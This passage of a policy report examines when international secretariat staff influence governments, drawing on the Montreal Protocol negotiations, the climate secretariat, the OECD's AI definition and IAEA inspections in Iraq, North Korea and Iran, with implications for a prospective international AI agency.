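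| Type of issue | FAO: cases with influence | WHO, ILO and UNESCO: cases with influence |
|---|---|---|
| Complex and contested | 1 of 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Complex only | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Contested only | 1 of 1 | No cases |
| Neither | No cases | 1 of 5 |
| All | 5 of 5 | 6 of 12 |

Testing whether autonomy of will matters requires comparing the FAO with the other agencies on the same type of issue. Staff at every agency had influence when issues were both complex and contested, so only the six decisions that were complex but not contested can show a difference. FAO staff had influence in three out of three of these, and staff at the other agencies in one out of three. If four successes fell at random among six decisions, the FAO would get three out of three one time in five, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

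The difference could be even smaller, depending on one score. In the raw data in the accepted manuscript of *Conditions of Influence*, the FAO's 2009 agreement on port controls has a score of 0, although both that chapter and the 2022 article count it as a success. The 0 may be a mistake, but if it is correct, the comparison becomes two out of three against one out of three.

The sample also supports a narrower claim than the term "autonomy of will" suggests. All four agencies qualified on differentiation, and the FAO stood out only for cohesion. The finding may therefore be about permanent jobs and shared backgrounds, and have little to do with independent leaders or research units.

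The finding about autonomy of action has the same weakness, because only the WHO had such autonomy. WHO staff influenced two of their four decisions, the same as staff at the ILO and UNESCO. Ege and colleagues conclude that autonomy of action is largely irrelevant when staff have no autonomous will, but they point out that none of the agencies they studied had both. The finding therefore doesn't show that money and formal powers are unimportant.

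There is better evidence that staff have more influence when a decision is both complex and contested, and this pattern doesn't depend on one agency. Outside the FAO, staff influenced all four such decisions and only two of the other eight. If the six cases of influence were spread at random among the twelve decisions, a split this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. The researchers didn't choose their cases at random, so this figure is only a rough guide. Staff influence was also only partial in two of the four complex and contested decisions.

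### What earlier research found

In *International bureaucracies and their influence on policy-making*, a 2016 review of fifty years of research, Eckhard and Ege identified 83 books and articles. They found general agreement that international staff influence policy, and that the extent varies with a decision's scope and political importance. Scholars disagreed about most other things, including how the influence works. We also can't work out from these 83 publications how often staff succeed. Drawing on the review, Jörgens, Kolleck and Well (2024) note in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on environmental secretariats, that few of the publications were designed to explain staff influence. In most, it was an incidental finding of research on something else.

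The best-known comparison is *Managers of Global Change* (2009), edited by Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner. Its nine case studies range from the World Bank's environment department to the secretariats of UN treaties. It distinguishes cognitive influence (on what people know and believe), normative influence (on rule-making) and executive influence (on how countries carry out those rules). Influence depended heavily on the leaders and staff, including their attitudes and strategies. Size was a poor guide to influence, since the tiny secretariat of the ozone treaties was powerful.

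Biermann and Siebenhüner's team defined influence more broadly than Ege and colleagues, who object that if spreading information counts, it is hard to find a secretariat without influence. The objection is fair, but Ege's narrower definition leaves out the influence of a secretariat scientist who changes how ministers think about a problem for ten years without changing the text of any resolution.

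Climate policy is an awkward case for the idea that staff have influence when an issue is complex and contested, since few issues are more so. *Reflections on the Role of International Public Administrations in the Anthropocene* (Biermann, 2024) recalls that the 2009 study of the climate secretariat found it in a "straitjacket" because governments in a bitter dispute kept it under strong pressure. Newer research cited in the same paper finds that the secretariat freed itself from these constraints after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, with the permission of governments that had lost their collective leadership. Climate policy was complex and contested throughout, but governments became willing to let the staff do more.

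### Formal autonomy and actual behaviour

Measuring autonomy from contracts and budgets may be misleading if governments' willingness matters so much. *Means of Bureaucratic Influence* (2024) compares formal autonomy with how staff behave in nine secretariats, using interviews with 124 people at headquarters between 2015 and 2017. It finds no dominant pattern. Staff at the UN refugee agency had little formal autonomy but said they were ready to take positions that clashed with those of important donors. The ILO, UNESCO and the OECD had fairly high autonomy, but their staff mostly waited for requests. One ILO official said, "We are the pen holders, we do as told".

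This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 study, in which the ILO had neither kind of autonomy. The results differ partly because the 2024 chapter adds up eight indicators, so a strong research unit can make up for a mixed workforce, whereas the 2022 study required both parts of each pair. The FAO is harder to explain, because the 2024 chapter places it, with some reservations, among the passive secretariats. Perhaps staff who usually wait to be asked take the lead on a few decisions they care about. The 2022 sample would pick up those decisions if they were the ones people remembered.

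The political scientist Ranjit Lall also doubts that formal rules can secure autonomy. *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) compared how well international organisations performed, partly using donor governments' official evaluations. Lall argued that the main threat to performance was governments using organisations for narrow national ends, rather than staff escaping control. Organisations that were independent of governments in practice performed better, and they owed this independence to alliances with partners other than governments and to technically complex work. Lall expanded the argument in the book *Making International Institutions Work* (2023). However, good performance doesn't show that staff influence decisions. An agency can deliver food aid well while its staff change nothing that members decide, and donors may rate an agency highly because it does what they like.

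In a survey of senior officials in finance ministries and central banks in more than 80 countries, the influence of a secretariat's advice depended partly on how specific its work was to the official's own country. A finance ministry might therefore pay more attention to an AI agency's assessment of how exposed the country's banks are to AI-assisted fraud than to its general report on dangerous models. But the officials were describing advice on national policy, which each government is free to reject, so the survey is weaker evidence of what happens when governments must agree on a common rule.

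### A security matter dominated by two states

A simple reading of the 2022 study is much too hopeful about the staff of an AI agency. It implies that they would have influence even with little autonomy, because frontier AI is complex and the United States and China disagree about whether global controls should exist at all.

Ege and colleagues deliberately chose similar agencies. All four were more than 50 years old, worked on social policy and gave each member an equal vote, and the researchers limit their conclusions to bodies of this kind. Only two of the 17 decisions were treaties. Most of the others were resolutions, strategies and voluntary guidelines, which a government can accept and then neglect. From the cases that didn't fit their pattern, the researchers found that staff had less influence when a decision mattered a lot to members, either because it was binding or because it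 had direct practical consequences. A rule that could delay the release of an American or Chinese AI model might well be binding and have direct practical consequences.

Disagreement among states would also help an AI agency's staff less than it helped the WHO's. WHO staff got their disease plan past reluctant governments by working through Russia, which helped them reach a large group of developing countries. That strategy works well when every country's vote counts equally. An AI agency's staff could assemble a majority of a hundred countries and still achieve little if the two states with the leading developers refused to cooperate. If those two had already made a deal, disagreement among the other states would give the staff little influence.

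The United States and China have the experts to examine frontier models themselves, so they don't have to depend on the staff even when the issues are complex. International staff might therefore change what Kenya or Chile thinks about a model without changing what the United States or China does about it.

Staff may have a better chance of changing decisions while the subject is new. Jörgens and colleagues suggest that secretariats can have relatively high influence in emerging fields, and cite research on internet governance that credits OECD staff with a stronger shift towards data protection. Few governments have firm views yet on what counts as a near miss with an AI system or how to write up a failed safety test. An early staff proposal could settle such questions, as long as no major power thinks the answer will hurt its companies.

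### Which cases researchers choose, and whom they ask

Research on secretariats leans towards successes. Bauer and colleagues repeat an earlier scholar's complaint that most studies show staff achieving influence without comparing those cases with failures. Their own comparison includes six failures among its 17 cases, but it starts from decisions that people remembered as important. It also leaves out decisions in which staff took no part and those they made without the members. Routine decisions are largely missing too. Staff may have written many of those unopposed, and may have handled only the logistics for others. The success rate of 11 out of 17 could therefore be too high or too low for an agency's ordinary business.

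Much of the evidence about what staff did comes from the staff themselves. The WHO official who described the staff as an "invisible hand" may have been boasting. Other officials have reason to play down their part, because members trust a secretariat more when it looks neutral. Jörgens and colleagues point out that staff often hide their preferences or present them as somebody else's. Delegates' accounts can correct some of these distortions. In the WHO case, a government official and a member of staff independently told Ege and colleagues that taking the disease issue to the UN General Assembly had been a deliberate strategy of the secretariat. But delegates can't report manoeuvres they never noticed, and those may include the most effective ones.

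The researchers also relied mainly on the same interviews to judge both the issue and the outcome. A coder who has just read how staff rescued a difficult negotiation may be more likely to call the issue complex and contested, which would exaggerate the effect of these conditions. A small group of scholars produced much of this work. Jörn Ege co-wrote the 2016 review, the 2021 case studies and the 2022 comparison, and Michael Bauer co-wrote the last two. The 2022 data and code are public, so another team could repeat the analysis, but it would need new interviews to check whether the scores were right.

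## Can staff steer governments by setting the agenda and drafting the text?

Staff can steer governments through the texts they draft, but mostly among outcomes that the most powerful members could accept. The strongest example of their influence is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), himself wrote the figures into the draft of its central article. Governments would probably have made an ozone treaty without Tolba, though perhaps a later or weaker one.

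### How a draft steers a negotiation

Members usually have formal control of the agenda, so staff who want something discussed look for a government to propose it, or publish a report that makes the issue awkward to ignore. Governments often leave the first draft to the secretariat, because they distrust each other's drafts and few delegations have the time or knowledge to write one. UNEP's staff did the drafting early in the ozone talks, and UNEP's *Draft Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, with Commentary* (1982) names them on its cover.

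A first draft tends to last because changing a sentence requires a delegate to notice a problem, write a better version and persuade the others to prefer it. A two-person delegation without a relevant technical expert may examine only the points its minister asked about. Once two governments have traded a concession in one paragraph for a concession in another, neither wants to reopen either paragraph.

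Staff can use drafting to influence what governments agree to. For *The Ozone Secretariat* (2007), Steffen Bauer interviewed officers of the small Nairobi office that serves the ozone treaties. They told him that they could foresee which phrases would cause trouble and reword them so that governments would accept them, or sometimes not notice them. They could also force a discussion. If a draft decision requires the secretariat to monitor progress on an obligation and no government objects, the staff gain the right to ask about it at every later meeting. A government that wants the clause removed has to object openly, which draws attention to the issue it hoped others would ignore. The head of the office played down this influence, telling Bauer that a draft means nothing until governments adopt it. That is legally correct, but governments do adopt much of what the staff draft.

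Delegations rarely settle the hardest points in the full meeting. Somebody invites eight or ten of them to a smaller meeting and asks each privately what it could accept. That person learns every government's limits, which no single government knows, and can propose a figure that falls within them. The other delegations then receive a text that the largest members have more or less agreed on, and have little time left to oppose it.

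### Tolba and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that required no cuts in CFCs. At the last moment, the United States and its allies added a resolution authorising UNEP to reopen talks and aim for a binding treaty in 1987. Tolba had pressed for the resolution, but he needed governments to propose and pass it.

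The talks began in December 1986 under an Austrian chairman, Winfried Lang. By the end of the second session, in February 1987, Lang had drafted an article with a freeze on CFCs, a schedule of cuts and regular reviews. Tolba had not yet taken part in person. That month John Whitehead, a senior official at the US State Department, urged him to take an active role, according to an internal memo by Negroponte (1987), *Ozone Protection Negotiations*.

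European and American delegates left the February meeting with quite different predictions of ozone loss. To prepare for the April session, Tolba's staff at UNEP brought the leading modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany. The modellers ran nine scenarios through their separate models and got very similar results. Tolba told delegates that they could no longer oppose controls by pointing to disagreement among scientists, according to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987). Japan's delegate complained that Japan had not been invited to Würzburg.

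Tolba then asked for much more than most governments wanted. He proposed that countries freeze CFC production and use in 1990 at 1986 levels and cut production by 20 per cent every two years, reaching zero in 2000. Sweden and Norway welcomed this. The United States also wanted to eliminate nearly all emissions in steps, but named no dates at the session. The European Community, whose members had large CFC producers, would accept one automatic cut of 20 per cent. Japan wanted a "realistic" treaty that many countries could join, and the Soviet Union was content to begin at modest levels.

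Lang had to leave the meeting after two days. Tolba took charge of the control measures and met privately with the heads of a few delegations. Negroponte's list of these delegations includes the United States, Britain, Canada, Norway, Japan and the Soviet Union, but no developing country. When the text came out, Ghana's delegate pointed out how few experts from developing countries were taking part. Colombia's delegate complained that working papers had not been issued in Spanish.

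Tolba issued the new article under his own title. The table compares it with the opening positions and with UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987), which followed another round of private talks in Brussels.

| Proposal | Largest cut from 1986 levels | How that cut would take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tolba's opening proposal, April | 100% by 2000 | On a fixed schedule, with scientific reviews |
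| European Community, April | 20% | Automatically, with any further cut left to later reviews |
| Tolba's text after private talks, April | 50% | Either after 6 years if a majority voted for it, or after 8 years unless two-thirds voted against it |
| Seventh draft, July | 50% | After 8 or 10 years, unless two-thirds of members, accounting for at least half of world consumption, voted against it |

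The choice between the two voting rules in the April text could decide the outcome. Suppose the treaty has 100 members, of whom 40 want the second cut and 60 don't. Under the first rule the cut fails, because it needs a majority. Under the second it goes ahead, because its opponents need 67 votes to stop it. The July draft contained only the second type of rule. According to a footnote, Tolba had inserted every figure in the article after the Brussels talks, while government lawyers had prepared its structure.

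Negroponte reported that no delegation had formally accepted the April text. Canada, Switzerland and the Nordic countries thought it might be too weak, and the Community, Japan and the Soviet Union thought it might be too strong. But they generally agreed that the final treaty would probably look much like it.

They were right about the main number. The treaty that governments signed in Montreal in September 1987 called on industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported. Other figures changed more between the July draft and the final treaty. The draft would have let countries that used less than 0.1 or 0.2 kilograms of CFCs per person delay their cuts by five or ten years. The treaty set the delay at ten years and raised the limit to 0.3 kilograms, which covered nearly every developing country.

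In UNEP's *Protecting our atmosphere for generations to come* (2012), Tolba described the last days of the treaty negotiations. The ministers' conference opened without agreement on how to achieve the cut, so he asked for an adjournment and kept consulting privately. By late afternoon on the second of three days, the ministers had left to get ready for the mayor's reception, expecting no treaty. Tolba arrived there with the news that the remaining points were settled.

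### How much was due to Tolba?

Tolba got a treaty on time with half the cut he had asked for. But there are several good reasons to think governments would have done much the same without him.

The United States had its own strong interest in the protocol. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that American decisions largely produced the protocol, and that domestic costs and benefits drove those decisions. Americans stood to lose so much from skin cancer and other harm that making the cuts would have left them better off even if no other country had joined. On this account, Tolba was helping the most powerful government in the negotiations get something it already wanted. The State Department's request that he become more active fits this account well.

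DuPont, the American company that made nearly a quarter of the world's CFCs in the mid-1970s, had also come out in favour of international limits in September 1986, before the talks opened. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, trace this partly to profits. DuPont's main CFCs earned little, and substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much. But customers would buy the substitutes only if governments restricted the old chemicals. The company also feared strict regulation at home. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that the protocol is a standard example of business influence on environmental treaties. But DuPont's interests don't explain the whole result. It wanted a transition of 20 or 30 years, and its European competitors at first accepted only limits that would let output keep growing.

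New science mattered too. British researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and it frightened the public. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, the chief American negotiator, Benedick (2005), calls science the indispensable element in the treaty's success. But he also recalls that most scientists still regarded the hole as an anomaly during the talks, because it didn't fit their models. Firm proof that CFCs were to blame came in March 1988, six months after the signing.

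Even the parts of the treaty that look most like Tolba's work had other sources. Lang's draft already included the freeze, the cuts and the reviews, and the Community's delegate said the draft had greatly helped the Community rethink its position. Switzerland had proposed a 50 per cent cut at the April session. With the Americans supporting near-elimination and the Europeans a 20 per cent cut, a skilled chairman from any neutral country might have ended up at about half. Governments' own negotiators did much of the remaining drafting. The American negotiator Robert Reinstein recalled in an oral history for the diplomatic archive ADST that he was responsible for US work on the control, trade and developing-country articles. Meanwhile, Benedick was in a back room arguing over target years and percentages, so Tolba's figures were still open to challenge in September.

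There is some evidence on the other side. Part of the Reagan administration wanted to weaken the American position that spring, and Negroponte argued against them by warning that the press had praised Tolba's text as a tentative accord, so departing far from it would be politically damaging. The draft was limiting what the United States could comfortably do, even though no government had accepted it. Reagan later decided in favour of strong controls, but Benedick describes the episode as a near miss.

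Tolba may also have passed on information that companies would not have believed from one another. He wrote that American executives told him privately they were a year or two from having substitutes, and that when he repeated this to the Europeans with the Americans present, both sides agreed to halve production. European producers had suspected DuPont of hiding a breakthrough, so a neutral go-between could well have helped. But Tolba was writing 25 years later about his own success, and he gets the year of the Vienna Convention wrong in the same article.

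Nearly all participants and scholars praise Tolba. Bauer found the praise so uniform that he warned of hagiography, though he also recorded a few complaints about Tolba's ego. It seems fair to credit Tolba with helping governments reach agreement by the deadline, and possibly with making the second cut hard to cancel, but the evidence that he changed the size of that cut is weak.

Later events are also a reason for caution about Tolba's influence. In August 1989 he proposed a total ban by 2005. The following year governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000, the date he had first asked for in 1987. But the proof against CFCs had arrived in the meantime, and governments went further than his latest request.

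### The climate secretariat

The secretariat of the UN climate convention had about 500 employees and 90 million dollars a year by 2017, while the ozone office had 18 people and little more than 4 million dollars when Bauer studied it. Yet the political scientist Per-Olof Busch concluded in 2009 that the climate secretariat, the one in the "straitjacket", had no political influence of its own.

A chapter by Thomas Hickmann and colleagues in Jörgens, Kolleck and Well's *International Public Administrations in Environmental Governance* (2024) describes how the UN climate secretariat became more active after the Copenhagen summit. Its staff began working through cities, companies and campaign groups, hoping these would push governments. In 2011 the secretariat launched Momentum for Change, which gives awards to promising climate projects. Its mandate didn't cover such work, so the team under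 its head, Christiana Figueres, raised money from private foundations, which left governments with no official ground to object. In 2014 the secretariat helped Peru launch a public register of climate pledges, which listed 12,549 commitments by 2017. The aim was to get governments to agree to more at the 2015 Paris conference by showing them that their own cities and companies wanted it.

Hickmann and colleagues count this as influence because the secretariat changed what other people did, though they concede that its activities may not have a discernible impact on climate policy. There is little evidence that the outcome would have been different without the secretariat. The register drew on existing databases, so most of those cities and companies had probably already made their pledges. Peru, France and the UN Secretary-General's office helped to run the largest campaign before Paris,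 and the secretariat played a relatively small part in starting it. The staff clearly became more autonomous, but it is much harder to show that they changed any of the text of the Paris Agreement.

Governments specifically asked Tolba to run the ozone negotiation, with a deadline, while climate staff served talks that governments controlled closely. This difference explains the contrast more than formal powers do. Biermann points out that governments designed UNEP to be small, gave it only voluntary funding and withheld any formal right to initiate new legal norms.

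Leadership also differed, though heads of secretariats adjust to what large states will tolerate. Marco Gonzalez, one of Tolba's successors in ozone politics, was more cautious with governments, and an officer suggested to Bauer that anxiety about the US administration might explain this. A bolder head of the climate secretariat in 1997 would have faced a US Senate that had voted 95 to 0 against the kind of treaty being negotiated in Kyoto.

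The economic stakes probably mattered most. According to Sunstein, prominent studies suggested that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States far more than it gained, even if every country complied. CFCs came from a handful of companies that could sell something else, while greenhouse gases came from most of the economy, so no wording could have hidden the cost of cutting them from finance ministries. Two cases aren't enough to separate these causes, but Tolba probably couldn't have inserted the figures at Kyoto.

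### The OECD's definition of AI

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, influenced later laws without a treaty. In 2018 it convened more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups to work on principles for AI, and its secretariat organised the work. Member governments then negotiated the text and adopted it on 22 May 2019 as a recommendation, which doesn't legally bind them. It calls for AI that is, among other things, transparent, safe and respectful of human rights. It also defines an AI system, and that definition has been adopted more widely than most of the principles.

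In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares successive definitions of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition described a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". In 2023 the OECD dropped "human-defined", added "content" to the list of outputs and described the system as inferring how to produce them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 repeats most of that wording, and the UN's scientific panel on AI used a looser version in July 2026.

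The European case is important because the AI Act is binding law. A company whose software falls outside the definition escapes the act's rules for AI systems, so wording from a body that can't bind anyone now helps decide who has legal duties. But legislators restored the idea that a system is "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which the OECD had removed in 2023. Salvaggio thinks such changes are political, because a definition that leaves out designers makes it easier to overlook their responsibility for harm. The UN panel's version leaves out objectives.

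It is unclear how much of the OECD's influence on the European Union's definition of AI came from its staff. The EU would have defined AI anyway, and the OECD text mainly affected the wording and how closely it matched other countries' rules. Comparing the published versions can't show whether a staff member, an outside expert or a national delegate came up with a given phrase. If the experts wrote the text and governments approved it, the staff's influence lies in which experts they invited and what material they gave them. Biermann credits the OECD's economists with considerable power over how people discuss policy, which makes a larger staff role plausible but doesn't establish it.

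The definition probably spread so easily because governments gave up little by adopting it. Officials who need a definition save months by taking one that dozens of countries have already accepted, and companies prefer the same definition everywhere.

### When governments take back the pen

Governments read a draft more closely when it threatens someone they care about, and skilful drafting is then of little use to staff if those governments also control the facts. Years after the Montreal Protocol was agreed, Californian strawberry growers and golf course managers wanted to keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, and they persuaded the US government to seek more and more exemptions. The protocol's staff could advise the expert panel that reviewed these requests, but they depended on governments for the figures, and the United States repeatedly withheld data about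 its producers.

Staff therefore have their best chance of shaping a text when the main powers want an agreement but are stuck on its terms, as with ozone in 1987, or when those powers don't much care about the terms, as with the definition of AI. Neither condition would hold for a limit on how capable an AI model may be before its developer has to stop, as long as the United States sees no need for global controls. US diplomats would read every figure in a draft, and might refuse to discuss a draft that contained any.

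In 1985, governments gave UNEP a deadline in the ozone negotiations, through a resolution that the United States had proposed. Tolba, UNEP's head, could hold governments to the date because they had set it themselves. António Guterres's request for an AI framework within a year set a similar deadline, but it came from an executive head rather than from governments.

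## Does the power to inspect give staff influence?

Inspection gives staff a good deal of influence over what governments know, less over what a governing board decides, and very little over what states then do. Unlike Tolba, who depended on governments that already wanted a treaty, inspectors can discover facts that a government wants to hide, but they need that government to let them in.

Most of the evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes civil nuclear power and checks that countries don't use it to make weapons.

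### How a sample becomes a vote

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a safeguards agreement, which lets IAEA staff check their nuclear material. The government first declares what it has and where. Inspectors visit those places, weigh and count the material, check seals and cameras, and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. Laboratories then search the cloths for tiny particles of uranium. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent and weapons need about 90, so a particle at 60 per cent in a plant that declared only 5 needs explaining. (It is much less certain that an AI model would leave comparable traces.)

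Somebody must then judge what the results mean, because accounts don't balance exactly even when nothing has been stolen. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent. Its books could be out by 80 kilograms from measurement error alone, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

| Step | What staff can choose | What governments control |
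|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Which gaps to query | The inspected state decides what to declare |
| Inspection | Timing and targets, within the agreement | The state can refuse entry or reject individual inspectors |
| Sample analysis | Methods, and which results to recheck | Some of the laboratories belong to member states |
| Judgement | Whether a gap looks like an error or concealment | Other states can share intelligence or withhold it |
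| Director general's report | Whether to report, when, and in what words | Members lobby over the wording |
| Board vote | What to put in briefings | 35 governments decide, usually by simple majority |
| Security Council | What to put in briefings | 15 governments decide, and five of them have a veto |

Under the IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the director general, who must pass the report to the board. The board must then report any non-compliance it finds to the Security Council. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) explains that, in practice, directors general may try to settle a problem with the state first, and the board may do nothing even when a breach is clear. Members have never agreed on what "non-compliance" means.

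In 2003 governments argued over whether Mohamed ElBaradei, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, should use the word "non-compliance" about Iran, which had hidden nuclear work for years. The United States wanted him to, because the agency's Statute would then seem to require that the case go to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and preferred that he avoid it. The agency's lawyers told ElBaradei that the choice was his. He reported "breaches" of Iran's obligation to comply, and the board repeated his language.

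The timing suggests that ElBaradei's wording didn't sway the board. Three weeks earlier, the three European foreign ministers had indicated to Iran that it could avoid referral if it suspended enrichment and accepted wider inspections. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department at the time, names Iran's acceptance as the main reason the board didn't refer it that November (Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*). ElBaradei's wording probably made it easier for the Europeans to carry out a policy they had already chosen.

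The board has also chosen not to send some clear breaches to the Security Council. In November 2004 ElBaradei reported that South Korea had failed to declare experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium. Three months later he reported that Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of a uranium compound, along with experiments that continued until 2003. The board referred neither case. South Korea had admitted its experiments and was taking part in talks on North Korea's weapons, and members didn't want to put Egypt in the same category as Iran. Findlay counts eight cases of non-compliance since 1991, while the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counts six. Findlay probably includes South Korea and Egypt, where staff reported breaches but the board made no formal finding.

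Goldschmidt wanted the board to treat every special report on a country as a report of non-compliance unless staff stated otherwise. That would move much of the decision from governments to staff. Staff might then bury serious breaches in the agency's annual report to avoid starting a crisis. Goldschmidt thought this unlikely, since a cover-up could ruin the agency's credibility. But the 2003 episode shows that a director general does weigh the political effect of a word, so the risk is greater than Goldschmidt allows.

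### Who employs and pays the inspectors

The IAEA has about 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. They are part of a safeguards staff that, by the IAEA's count, numbered 848 people from 95 countries in 2023. That year there were 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations to cover, or about four for each inspector.

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) lists a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, of which €171.4 million is for verification. The staff had proposed an increase to match inflation, but members agreed only to keep the cash amount unchanged, so the agency must do more work with money that buys less. It needs another €187.6 million in voluntary contributions for activities that the regular budget doesn't cover. Members are also late in paying €124.2 million, nearly a third of what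 they owed for 2025, according to the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*.

The board appoints the director general for four years, with the approval of all the members, and the Statute sets no limit on reappointment. Hans Blix served for 16 years and ElBaradei for 12. In 2005 the United States tried to deny ElBaradei a third term but gave up when it found little support. Three years earlier, it had succeeded in removing Bustani as head of the chemical weapons organisation. A director general who serves several terms can outlast governments that resent a finding, but needs the votes of member governments to be reappointed every four years.

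Ordinary staff have less security. Under its Statute, the agency is to keep permanent staff "to a minimum", and most professional staff leave after about seven years. This turnover brings in people who know current technology, but many of them will soon need another employer, perhaps their own government. The Statute forbids staff to take outside instructions and forbids member states to try to influence them. But an inspected state can still reject particular inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the agency's most experienced ones.

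### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site at Tuwaitha and found its declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. It was enriching uranium with huge electromagnets at one plant, building more capacity elsewhere, and designing a bomb.

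The staff had followed the rules. The Statute promises inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but safeguards agreements confined routine visits to agreed points in declared facilities. Staff could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but had never used this power to look for a hidden site. Governments that knew more didn't tell the staff. This is a good example of the failure Barnett and Finnemore describe, in which officials faithfully follow a procedure after it has stopped serving its purpose. But governments had written this procedure, and many liked it that way.

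Iraq's defeat gave inspectors much greater powers. The Security Council required Iraq to reveal and destroy its nuclear weapons programme, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying away electromagnets for enriching uranium while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The inspectors learned more in a few months than their colleagues had in the previous decade, mainly because they could now go where they liked.

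Staff then used the embarrassment to win wider powers everywhere. Blix told the board in January 1992 that the agency already had the authority to request special inspections at undeclared sites, and the board confirmed this the next month. Staff also drew up a programme of reforms. They argued that existing agreements already allowed some of the measures, such as wiping surfaces in declared plants for particles, so these could begin at once, while the others needed new legal authority. The board accepted this division, so the staff's legal judgement allowed part of the programme to avoid a long negotiation.

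Governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved in May 1997. A country that adopts it must declare much more of its nuclear work, including research and uranium mining, and must let inspectors into more places at short notice. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer on the agency's staff, was the main author of the draft, which governments spent most of a year changing. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, governments would surely have tightened inspections somehow. But few of them could have designed the system themselves, so this is probably the clearest case of the agency's staff changing a rule.

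The protocol greatly affects what staff can conclude. For 2023, they found that all nuclear material in 74 countries remained in peaceful use. For another 107 countries, they could conclude this only about the material that governments had declared.

Each country decides whether to adopt the protocol. Saudi Arabia hasn't signed it, and a planned nuclear deal with the United States doesn't require it to (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). Rafael Grossi, the current director general, called the deal "very satisfactory" on inspections while he was running for UN Secretary-General, an appointment the United States can block. There is no evidence that this affected his judgement, but no rule stops a serving head from seeking a job from the governments whose arrangements he assesses.

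Governments resisted when staff tried to go further. In 2013 the director general set out a "state-level concept", which would have left more to staff's judgement by having them plan inspections for a country as a whole rather than apply the same formula to each facility. Rockwood, in *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, recalls a "decidedly vitriolic response" and adds that some members used the occasion to question older measures as well.

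### A refused inspection in North Korea

North Korea let inspectors in for the first time in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. Staff checked this by measuring the element americium in plutonium samples. Separation removes americium, which then builds up again as one form of plutonium slowly decays, so the amount in a sample shows roughly when the separation took place. The samples pointed to at least three operations between 1989 and 1991. The nuclear waste didn't match the declared plutonium either.

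The staff could therefore show that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The evidence needed to settle that was probably at two waste sites that North Korea hadn't declared. American satellite photographs showed that it had tried to disguise one of them.

In February 1993 Blix demanded a special inspection of both sites, and North Korea refused. His staff showed the board the American photographs. The board backed the demand, and North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board voted 28 to 2 to report the country to the Security Council, which only called on it to comply.

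Here the staff influenced what governments knew and what the board did. The United States already suspected North Korea, but it had no samples of its own from the site. An accusation based only on American photographs would have persuaded fewer governments. Blix also chose to demand the inspection when he could have kept asking questions.

He had no control over what happened next. In October 1994 the United States made a deal with North Korea to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The deal put off the inspection for years, and the inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The staff's discovery had helped bring about the negotiation, but the Americans were willing to leave the staff's question unanswered because stopping future production mattered more to them.

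The refusal also seems to have discouraged anyone from trying again. In 2008 Syria denied inspectors access to several places after they found uranium particles at Dair Alzour, a site Israel had bombed the year before. Goldschmidt wanted the board to give Syria 30 days to open up and then call for a special inspection, but the board didn't.

### Lent inspectors and employed inspectors in Iraq

In 1991 the Security Council gave the search for Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles to a separate commission, UNSCOM. Most of its inspectors were on loan from governments, which went on paying them. This let UNSCOM quickly assemble weapons experts who were good at the work. They destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons. They also noticed that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted to having made biological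 weapons.

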